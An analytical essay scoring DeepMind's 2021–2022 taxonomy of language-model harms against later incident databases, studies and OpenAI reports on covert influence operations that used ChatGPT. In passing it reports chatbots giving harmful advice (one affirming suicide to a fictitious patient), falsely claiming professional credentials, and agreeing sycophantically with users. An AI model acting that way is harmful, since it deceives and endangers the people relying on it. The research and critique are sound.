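# How the 2021–2022 forecasts of language model harms compare with later evidence

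## What researchers forecast in 2021 and 2022

A language model is a computer system trained to predict which words are likely to follow a passage of text. By repeatedly picking from those words, it can write, answer questions or run a chatbot. In 2021 and 2022, before most people had knowingly used one, researchers at AI laboratories and universities published structured lists, usually called risk taxonomies, of the harms that language models were causing or might cause. Many of these harms had not happened yet, so the lists were a kind of forecast. Researchers can now check them against several years of court records, incident reports, experiments and official figures.

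### Language models in 2021

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words, characters or pieces of words. The large models of 2021 built up the probability of a whole passage one token at a time:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make each batch of training text more probable. To generate text, software samples from the trained model's probabilities, usually starting from a user's prompt. Neither training nor sampling checks whether the text is true. A model that fits its training data well will also fit the prejudice, mistakes and private phone numbers in it. Much of what researchers forecast in 2021 follows from this.

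In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) trace the method behind large language models to the speech-recognition group that Frederick Jelinek led in the 1970s and 1980s. The new elements were their scale and the transformer, a 2017 network design that takes neighbouring words into account as it processes each word. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, and Gopher, which Google's DeepMind laboratory presented in 2021, could take on a new task with few or no examples in the prompt. That spared developers much of the work of building a separate system for each task.

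Hardly anyone outside the field talked to these models. Weidinger and colleagues noted that most chatbots and voice assistants of the time did not run on language models. Only a few research groups and application developers had access to the raw models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost a year after DeepMind first published its list.

Early uses of language models had already gone wrong. Researchers testing GPT-3 found that it linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Its predecessor, GPT-2, reproduced phone numbers and email addresses from its training text without any malicious prompting. In South Korea, the chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers, and a class action followed. A college student's blog post, written almost entirely by GPT-3, reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News, and few readers noticed that a model had written it.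 *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) gave a further reason to write harms down early. Research could quickly become a product, and so few outsiders had access to the models that the laboratories that built them were among the only groups able to test them.

### How DeepMind drew up its list

The same 23 authors published DeepMind's taxonomy in two versions. They began work in autumn 2020, finished a long report in summer 2021 and published it that December. They presented a shorter paper in June 2022 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Most of the forecast is therefore based on what people knew by mid-2021.

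Weidinger and colleagues started with horizon-scanning workshops, where people from different disciplines try to identify problems that have not appeared yet. They then filled gaps by reviewing work in philosophy, gender studies and political science, as well as technical benchmarks, policy papers and news reports. The workshops drew on DeepMind's own researchers, which is a narrow base for a list of harms to society at large. The team said they hoped to work with outside partners and communities later.

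DeepMind's list has had more influence than its rivals. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 taxonomies and similar documents on AI risk, containing 1,725 risks in total. The 2021 report was the most cited, with 1,106 citations by November 2025. Slattery and colleagues used the 2022 paper as the starting point for their own classification of harms, partly because of its breadth. Each version of DeepMind's list touches on 13 of the 24 kinds of harm in their final scheme, compared with eight for the average document. The list is the obvious main text to score because it is early, broad and widely read.

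It has six risk areas. Three of them start from the training text:

- **Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion.** A model mirrors the stereotypes and abuse in its data, treats some ways of living as the norm, or works badly in languages and dialects that the data barely covers.
- **Information hazards.** These are harms from true statements. A model repeats a private detail from its training data, or infers one, such as a user's religion, from what the user writes.
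- **Misinformation harms.** A model produces false or poor information although its user has no wish to deceive. The authors expected larger models to go on doing this, since a likely sentence need not be a correct one.

The other areas depend more on what people do with the models:

- **Malicious uses.** Someone sets out to cause harm, for instance with propaganda, fraud, malware or censorship.
- **Human-computer interaction harms.** A user in conversation with a chatbot comes to treat it as a person, trusts it too far or tells it too much.
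- **Environmental and socioeconomic harms.** Wide use consumes energy and water, changes jobs, competes with writers and artists, and benefits some groups more than others. The authors thought these the hardest effects to forecast, because so much turns on wider economic conditions.

### Observed and anticipated risks

Weidinger and colleagues classified each risk as observed if researchers had already shown it in language models, and as anticipated if nobody had yet seen it there but the authors thought it likely enough to list. They often anticipated a risk because an older technology had shown something similar, and they expected anticipated risks to become observed ones over time. The 2022 paper gives evidence and possible remedies for the observed risks and outlines the anticipated ones in less detail.

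The 2021 report and the 2022 paper both give a total of 21 risks, but the body of the 2022 paper contains only 20. The 2021 report lists eleven observed risks and ten anticipated ones, while the 2022 paper lists ten of each. The 2022 paper's summary table cannot confirm the count because it lists areas rather than single risks, but Slattery and colleagues copied out the risks with their labels and also arrived at 20. Between versions, the authors merged two risks into neighbouring ones and split another in two, so the 21 in the later abstract is presumably left over from the earlier text.

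| Risk area | Risk | 2021 label | 2022 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Observed |
| | Hate speech and offensive language | Observed | Observed |
| | Exclusionary norms | Observed | Observed |
| | Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Observed | Observed |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Observed | Observed |
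| | Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Leaking or inferring other sensitive information, such as business or military secrets | Anticipated | Folded into the two risks above |
| Misinformation harms | Spreading false or misleading information | Observed | Observed |
| | Material harm from false or poor information, e.g. in medicine or law | Observed | Observed |
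| | Leading users to unethical or illegal actions | Observed | Folded into the risk above |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Observed |
| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Writing code for cyberattacks (in 2021, also for weapons) | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Anticipated |
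| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes from giving an assistant a gender or ethnic identity | Observed | Observed |
| | Treating systems as human, leading to overreliance or unsafe use | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Exploiting users' trust to obtain private information | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Nudging, deceiving or manipulating users | Part of the risk above | Anticipated |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental harm from operating models | Observed | Observed |
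| | Greater inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Undermining creative economies | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Unequal access to the benefits | Observed | Anticipated |

In the 2022 version, nine of the ten anticipated risks fall under malicious uses, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm. Harm in these areas requires many people to be using the models, and few were in 2021. All the discrimination risks are classed as observed. Discrimination also fills about a third of the catalogue of harms in the 2021 report, which gives the most space to harms that researchers could measure in a laboratory.

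A risk could also be labelled "observed" once someone had shown the behaviour in a language model or a related system. Whether the behaviour would go on to hurt people, and how many, was still a forecast. The evidence for material harm from bad medical advice included a test in which medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it replied "I think you should". For assistants with a gender, the evidence came partly from a study of five South Korean voice assistants, a type of product that mostly did not use language models at the time. Disinformation moved from "anticipated" to "observed" on much the same evidence as before. That evidence consisted of experiments in which readers could not pick out machine-written fake news, and the student's blog post, and did not include an actual disinformation campaign.

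### What the authors put out of scope

Both versions cover harms from operating a finished language model. They leave out harms from training one, such as the working conditions of data labelers, the hardware supply chain and emissions from the training run. They also leave out systems that combine text with images or robotics, which the authors thought needed their own assessments.

Weidinger and colleagues also excluded harms that depend on a specific application, and the 2022 paper gives the example of a chatbot for psychotherapy. They made an exception only for general-purpose conversational agents, so some of the excluded harms were still covered. To illustrate overreliance, they had invented an exchange in which an anxious user asks for therapy and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified practitioner.

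The 2021 report also sets aside risks that depend on capabilities several years away, including superintelligence. For some of these, it refers readers to other work, such as a 2021 paper on language agents by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. The report does not weigh the benefits of language models against the risks.

Excluding a harm divided up the work and did not mean predicting that the harm would stay small, so a fair score has to treat these exclusions differently from a harm that the authors considered and played down. Weidinger and colleagues called their report "a snapshot in time" and expected to have missed risks that only time would reveal. But the stated limits do not explain every gap. When Slattery and colleagues tried to sort risks that other people had identified into the 2022 scheme, the ones that most often did not fit were failures of AI systems themselves, security weaknesses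 and attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or weak governance. Attacks on a language model are a hazard of operating it, so they belonged within the scope that DeepMind's authors had set.

### Other forecasts of the same period

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in March 2021. The title refers to their view that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They asked whether such models could be too big, and emphasized the energy that training consumes and the use of training sets too large to document properly. DeepMind's authors adopted much of their account of bias, including the worry that a model "locks in" the values of one community at one moment. Among other topics, DeepMind excluded the environmental impact of training, which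 was a central concern for Bender and her co-authors.

In August 2021 Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors, most of them at Stanford University, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt to many purposes, so a flaw in it can spread to every product built on it. The report is broader than DeepMind's, covering opportunities as well as risks, and including models that combine language with images and other kinds of data. Weidinger and colleagues refer their readers to it for more on those models.

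*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, by Alex Tamkin, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli, is the earliest of the group, from February 2021. It grew out of an interdisciplinary workshop on GPT-3 and is more doubtful about forecasting than the others, describing it as difficult to map out every possible misuse in advance. It also predicts that hiring people to write disinformation would remain cheaper than using a model. Weidinger and colleagues answered that it was "equally possible" that models would bring the cost down. This is one of the few points on which the forecasts of the period disagree.

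*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, published by Emily Dinan and colleagues in July 2021, covers only conversational systems. E2E stands for "end to end", meaning that one trained model handles the exchange from the user's message to the reply. The paper distinguishes three ways a chatbot can fail. In the instigator effect, the chatbot introduces harmful content itself. In the yea-sayer effect, it goes along with harmful content from the user. In the impostor effect, it gives unsafe advice in an emergency as though it were competent to do so. DeepMind's 2021 report mentions the first two effects only in connection with stereotypes, but the yea-sayer effect applies much more widely. It is an early description of what researchers now call sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user.

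## How to score a forecast that gives no probability or date

DeepMind's list gives no probability or date for any of its risks, which makes it hard to grade. Forecasts with probabilities are much easier to score, and there is a standard method for doing so.

### The Brier score

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way to grade weather forecasts that took the form of probabilities. For events that either happen or don't, the Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

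Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on Monday and a 30% chance on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. Monday contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Tuesday contributes (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is their average, 0.065. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25.

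Because the error is squared, forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance of rain is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on f, and the first is zero only when f equals p, so the expected score is best when the forecast matches the true chance.

The Brier score needs a probability for each forecast, and DeepMind's list gives none. Weidinger and colleagues included an anticipated risk if they considered it "sufficiently likely to merit attention", without saying how likely that was. Even a 5% chance of a serious harm may well merit attention. A scorer would have to make up the probabilities, and the result would depend on them. Suppose, for illustration, that eight of the ten anticipated risks of 2022 have since come about. If "sufficiently likely" meant 90%, the Brier score is 0.17. At 60% it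 is 0.20, and at 30% it is 0.41, which is far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

Without a deadline, no forecast on the list can be proven wrong, because a harm that has not happened yet still might. Weidinger and colleagues did exclude capabilities that were several years away in 2021, which suggests that the models of that time or their near successors should have been capable of everything on the list. But a model may be able to cause a harm for years before anyone uses it that way. The wording is also open to dispute. For example, "Making disinformation cheaper and more effective" combines two claims and sets no baseline for either.

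### Whether a checklist is a forecast at all

A defender of the taxonomy could object that it should not be scored as a forecast because it is a checklist of things to look out for. A safety inspector who puts "blocked fire exit" on a checklist is not predicting that an exit will be blocked, so finding every exit clear does not make the inspector wrong.

The paper's wording counts against reading the taxonomy as an inspector's list, which would not predict that the listed problems will occur. The paper says that anticipated risks are expected to become observed ones, and it describes the taxonomy as supporting "the exercise of foresight".

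Still, the objection is partly right. Neither version ranks the risks by likelihood or size, and the authors may have written most about the harms with the most research behind them, not the ones they feared most. Grading the list therefore measures where they directed attention more than the odds they would have given. A list of possible harms also rules nothing out. Checking whether each harm happened is not enough, because a list of every conceivable harm would miss nothing and still help no one decide what to work on first.

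### Four checks and four verdicts

Four checks can stand in for a numerical score:

1. Occurrence: whether the harm happened to people outside a laboratory. A test in which a model misbehaves is not enough.
2. Scale: how many people it affected and how badly.
3. Mechanism: whether it came about in the way the authors described.
4. Timing: when it first appeared, and whether that fits its label. An observed risk should have caused harm early on, and an anticipated one within the following few years.

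The mechanism check identifies forecasts that came true for a different reason than the one predicted. If a fire inspector predicts a fire from faulty wiring and an arsonist then burns the building down, the inspector was right that there would be a fire, but replacing the wiring would not have prevented it.

Each verdict compares a harm's later scale and severity with its prominence in the forecasts, or forecast weight. A harm was under-predicted if it turned out larger or more severe than its weight suggested, over-predicted if it fell short, and about right if it roughly matched. It is not yet scorable if the evidence does not exist or the harm takes decades to unfold. Forecast weight depends on a harm's share of the listed risks and on how much detail it received, and the two can differ. Discrimination, for example, accounts for four of the 21 risks in the 2021 report but takes up more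 of the text than that share would suggest. Each verdict is a judgement that readers can dispute, because there is no formula for making these comparisons.

### Where the incident records come from

Much of the evidence about scale comes from three public databases of incidents. An incident is a reported event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did so, but the databases use different criteria for which events count.

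The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and specialists. Volunteer editors review them and file all news reports about the same event under one number. The database records public allegations and does not rule on every factual claim, so an entry does not mean a court or regulator has found an AI system at fault.

People also review the entries in AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared how the databases define an incident. AIAAIC's definition covers a "sudden" event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm.

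The third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. In September 2026 AIM held about 17,048 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD's definition of an incident is the strictest of the three because it requires actual harm. But AIM also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, and an AI system decides which label applies. One hazard from September 2026 is a warning by the head of the Australian bank ANZ that AI might cause large job cuts, which is evidence of concern about jobs but not of any job losses.

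The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database into the seven broad domains of Slattery and colleagues' classification, which was based on DeepMind's. It is the closest thing to a running count of incidents under the forecasters' own categories. In an earlier edition, the tracker put 35% of all incidents under malicious actors, most of them fraud and targeted manipulation. For 2025 alone, the figure was 57%. Failures and limitations of AI systems came second overall, at 22%. In 51% of incidents, someone had caused the harm intentionally. On the current page, the MIT AI Risk Repository advises readers to treat such patterns as indicative.

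The tracker also rates how serious each incident was, which would be useful for judging scale, but these ratings are best treated as rough impressions. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models agreed at least that well with the ratings the reviewers settled on after discussion, but 0.31 is a low standard and ten incidents is a small sample.

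### What two studies of incidents found

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They merged the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and filtered the result by hand to 499 incidents. They did not use the OECD's monitor because it collects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. Two authors practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement. They recorded up to two harms and every contributing failure for each incident, so the totals exceed 499. If a report left it unclear whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake.

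Malicious use was the most common failure, contributing to 198 incidents (40%). Problems with how developers had collected and used data contributed to 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80, and hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, to 56 (11%). In most incidents the people harmed had not used the system but were, for instance, the subjects of a deepfake, a synthetic image, video or voice recording that passes for a real person. Li and colleagues contrast these findings with an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, in which most of the harm was not malicious and fell on the user.

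Malicious use accounted for four of the 20 risks DeepMind listed in 2022 and 198 of the 499 incidents, but this difference is weak evidence that DeepMind underestimated it by half. Only 219 of the incidents involved systems that produce text. The other 280 involved images, video, audio or a mixture, most of which lay outside what DeepMind set out to cover. Malicious use was the leading failure for every type of output except text, so many of the 198 incidents are of little use in assessing how well DeepMind judged language models.

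In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared expert concerns directly with incidents. The concerns were 967 risks that Slattery and colleagues had by then collected from 43 documents, and the incidents were all 869 in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign each incident to one of the seven domains three times and kept any answer that came up at least twice. The same method matched the human labels on the list of risks 83% of the time.

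They also looked at the risks that developers describe for their own models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Bias made up 44% of the risks mentioned, and technical failure made up 37%. Malicious use made up only 4% of the risks mentioned but accounts for 22% of incidents.

A crude measure of under- or over-prediction is a harm's percentage of all recorded incidents divided by its percentage of the risks the researchers listed. A ratio above 1 means the harm makes up a larger share of the recorded incidents than of the listed risks.

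| Kind of harm | Share of incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 2.2 |
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 1.3 |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 0.7 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.3 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | 0.2 |

The other two domains, discrimination and AI system failures, make up 51% of incidents and, by subtraction, about 40% of the listed risks. Judging by these figures, researchers paid too little attention to misinformation and far too much to jobs, inequality and the environment.

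Rao and colleagues call misinformation and malicious use blind spots, but they describe the attention to socioeconomic harm as forward-looking, since such harm takes longer to appear. That may well be right, but the ratio would be just as low if the researchers had been wrong to expect such harm.

### Why the ratios mislead

An obvious alternative explanation for the low ratios at the bottom of the table is that inequality and electricity use rise gradually, so there is often no single event for a journalist to report and no article for an editor to file. Li and colleagues make the same point about their own data, saying that harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear in databases of single events. Simon Mylius, a researcher who works on the MIT tracker, said in an interview for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that privacy and misinformation harms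 also look less obvious one incident at a time but add up to something significant.

Many of the incidents do not involve language models. Rao and colleagues' examples include a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and a Google image search that showed a Barbie doll as the first female "CEO", after eleven rows of men. According to Booth, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often before 2023. DeepMind's forecasts did not cover any of these.

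The 967 risks also aren't a forecast from 2021 or 2022. The list runs to 2024, so some of the people who described these risks were writing after the release of ChatGPT, when they could read news reports of real incidents. Only a small fraction of the risks come from DeepMind.

The January 2025 cut-off also affects the ratio, because reports of malicious use rose sharply that year. Using the MIT tracker's 35% for malicious use instead of Rao and colleagues' 22% raises the ratio from 1.3 to 2.1. Using the tracker's figure for 2025 alone, 57%, would raise it to 3.4. The comparison is rough because the two projects use different models to classify incidents, but a harm near the middle of the scale can become the most under-predicted within a year.

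Because the figures are shares, more incidents in one category also lower the figures for the others. If 8 of 100 incidents concern privacy and 100 deepfake scams are added, the privacy share falls to 4% even though the number of privacy incidents hasn't changed. Some of the counts are also small. Overreliance, at 2% of 869 incidents, is about 17 incidents, and if GPT-4o had put another 17 overreliance incidents in other categories, correcting the error would double the ratio.

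### Reporting bias

These problems arise only after somebody has noticed an incident and written it down. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, describes that process in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to look more closely at the local press, and then to work backwards through older stories that had received little or no attention abroad.

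Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Fourteen of those are among the 25 entries that Atherton grouped as political and civic influence operations. That group makes up 17% of the new entries with Kosovo included and 8% without it, so one editor's reading doubled the apparent share of a major category of harm. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groupings as measures of how often harms occur.

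The search also showed how much the database had been missing. Nobody has run a similar search for most other small countries, so their incidents presumably remain unrecorded. Atherton told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that all the world's reporting captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so whether the trend goes up or down depends partly on the denominator.

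Li and colleagues suspect that the databases overrepresent deepfakes, which make sensational and easily understood news, and underrepresent AI use at school or work that people have reason to hide. Reports also often omit the technology involved. Booth found that the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023, because victims usually know which website carried a scam but not which tool produced it. When the tool is unknown, it may be impossible to tell whether a language model played any part, which makes the mechanism check difficult.

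The timing check has to use the date of the event rather than the date its entry was added, because the two can be years apart. One of the entries added in mid-2026 concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. Recent years will therefore appear to have fewer events than they did until the editors add the missing entries.

Even a complete database would count very different events equally. One entry in Atherton's batch covers an investment scam network spread across 15,500 web domains. Another covers a resident of Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a caller using a relative's cloned voice. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count the harm from one model when it is spread over many people as an unsolved problem. They also ask how to match categories written for forecasting with records of past events. For now, a ratio of incident shares can suggest where to look, but judging a forecast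 requires better evidence, such as court records, official statistics or experiments.

### Hindsight and self-defeating forecasts

The scorer can also introduce errors. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of historical events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. He told some participants that a particular outcome had occurred, and they rated it as more likely than the other participants did, whether or not it was the true one. Asking people to answer as if they had not been told did not remove the effect.

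Anyone who reads a 2021 taxonomy today already knows about ChatGPT and much of what followed. That knowledge can make a vague sentence look like a precise prediction of a 2024 event, or an omission look like an obvious blunder. It helps to score only the written claim, including any mechanism it describes, and to compare it with what contemporaries expected. For instance, Tamkin and colleagues disagreed with DeepMind's researchers about whether models would make disinformation cheaper, so the answer was not obvious at the time.

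A forecast may also fail because people acted on it. If an engineer warns that a dam will burst and the owner reinforces it, the dam's survival should not count against the engineer. DeepMind hoped that some of its forecasts would be self-defeating in this way, since it published its list partly to guide repairs. The list gave the most detail on observed risks and suggested remedies for them, so developers had the most help in fixing the harms that carried the most weight in the forecast. Those harms would therefore tend to look over-predicted. The main candidate is toxic output from chatbots, which has fallen since 2021.

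Almost any failed warning can be excused by saying that developers prevented the harm. To accept this excuse, one would want evidence that the danger was real (for example, that a model still produces the harmful output when developers remove its safeguards), that developers took specific steps against it, and that the harm fell afterwards. A forecast that passes this test still counts as over-predicted, because that verdict depends on how much harm occurred, but it isn't a sign of poor judgement.

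## Cheaper and more persuasive disinformation

Disinformation is false information that people spread to mislead others. DeepMind's researchers forecast that language models would make it cheaper and more effective, mainly by cutting the cost of writing it. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues imagined a campaign in which a model produces hundreds of texts and a person picks the best ones. Propagandists could use these texts to sway opinion or inflate a share price. They could also flood a website with comments to make a minority view look like the majority's, much as bots had undermined a public consultation in 2017. Weidinger and colleagues added, in a passage on remedies, that models might make it affordable to personalise disinformation and deliver it interactively.

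The forecast covers both how much propaganda people can produce and how well it works. Later evidence on these two points has diverged.

### Early warnings and tests

OpenAI had acted on the same worry almost three years before DeepMind published its first report. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam among the possible misuses. OpenAI released larger versions in steps over the next nine months, a process it called a staged release, to give people time to study each model before the next came out.

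Outside partners tested the models in the meantime. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But when OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Withholding the model probably doesn't explain this, since more than five groups had told the company by August that they had built their own copies.

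GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. The most detailed test of its use for propaganda was CSET's *Truth, Lies and Automation*, which Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova published in May 2021. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The team tried GPT-3 on six tasks that are common in disinformation campaigns:

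| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Turn a headline into an article with a given worldview | Good, and more consistent after further training |
| Rewrite a news story with a different slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Invent material for a conspiracy theory | Easily copied the style of QAnon; effect on followers unknown |
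| Write divisive messages for particular groups | Credible within minutes when a person helped; used stereotypes and racist language |
| Change readers' minds | Moved survey answers on two foreign policy questions |

GPT-3 did best when a person wrote the prompts and checked the results. In an article about a 2020 protest in Washington, for example, it referred to "Mayor Trump", an error that an editor could fix before publication. It did worse on longer texts. CSET ran GPT-3's imitation news articles through its own classifier, which matched only 52% of the New York Times imitations to that newspaper.

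For the last task, the team surveyed 1,171 Americans. Respondents found GPT-3's messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, according to Dunhill's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (2021). Some respondents read five short messages against sanctions on China, written by GPT-3 and selected by people. According to CSET's summary, opposition to sanctions doubled, but Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) gives the researchers' figure as 50% more likely to oppose sanctions than a control group. Either would be a large shift for five short messages, but the researchers did not know how long it lasted. Musser also said they had no good way to know whether any real campaign was using such models.

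Some people at the time thought the alarm was premature. The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) argued that the coverage confused what GPT-3 might do with what it was doing.

### What OpenAI saw by March 2022

The first evidence from real users came three months after DeepMind's 2021 report. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020 and had designed its rules and monitoring around the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations, which are covert, organised efforts to sway public opinion. OpenAI had not foreseen some of the other misuses, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies,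 or had not expected them to be so common.

OpenAI also limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time, because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that such limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater risk. This fit CSET's tests from a year earlier, in which GPT-3 did best at writing short messages.

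The post gives no breakdown of cases, so it doesn't show how rare influence operations were. A careful operator would also have been harder to spot than someone selling miracle cures. Still, OpenAI had the best view of GPT-3's users, and it had prepared most for political propaganda but kept finding other kinds of misuse.

### Covert campaigns and their reach

Propagandists did start using language models. Morgan Wack and colleagues, in *Generative propaganda* (2025), studied DCWeekly, a website with links to Russian propaganda that began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. After the switch, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This is close to DeepMind's prediction that language models would make disinformation cheaper to produce.

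Producing such material does not ensure that anyone reads it. Since May 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT, and it often uses the Breakout Scale to rate their impact. Ben Nimmo, now a principal investigator at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020. It runs from 1, for an operation that stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts, to 6, for one that provokes a policy response or some other concrete action, or carries a call to violence.

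| Reported | Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel | Social media posts and comments | None above 2 |
| June 2026 | Two China-linked campaigns about AI policy in the United States | Covert campaigning with fake American accounts | 1 and 2 |
| August 2026 | Russian promotion of a self-described expert institute | Posts and replies advertising its website | Low 3 |
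| October 2026 | Russian front organisation in Latin America | Internal reports to a superior | 5 |

The 2024 ratings come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The low scores persisted as the models improved. Stop News, an operation OpenAI first described in October 2024, had an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok. By August 2025 its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them further or that the media had cited them. No post on Stop News's main X account had more than four retweets.

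The operation of August 2026 illustrates how little of a campaign may depend on a model. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to advertise the International Burke Institute, whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. The articles on the site did not come from ChatGPT. Of the 36 that OpenAI's investigators checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Copying a real scholar's work costs even less than prompting a model, and the result looks more authoritative.

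The Russian operation reported in October 2026 is the main exception to the pattern of low reach. OpenAI rated it 5, the first operation it had disrupted to reach that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators secretly controlled a research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superior, but also to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for Russians. The rating therefore reflects the success of the whole operation, to which ChatGPT contributed fairly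 little.

The operators of an Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists. About a dozen publications, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran or reprinted nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, a tactic close to the flooding that DeepMind had described, but the comments drew few likes, views or replies, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Across the campaigns it investigated, OpenAI found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

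These reports are incomplete because OpenAI can monitor its own users but not people who run downloadable models on private computers. It may also catch clumsier operators more often. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subject, too. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the company was not a neutral party when reporting on foreign campaigns against American data centers. The site also noted that engagement is an imperfect measure of impact.

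### Elections

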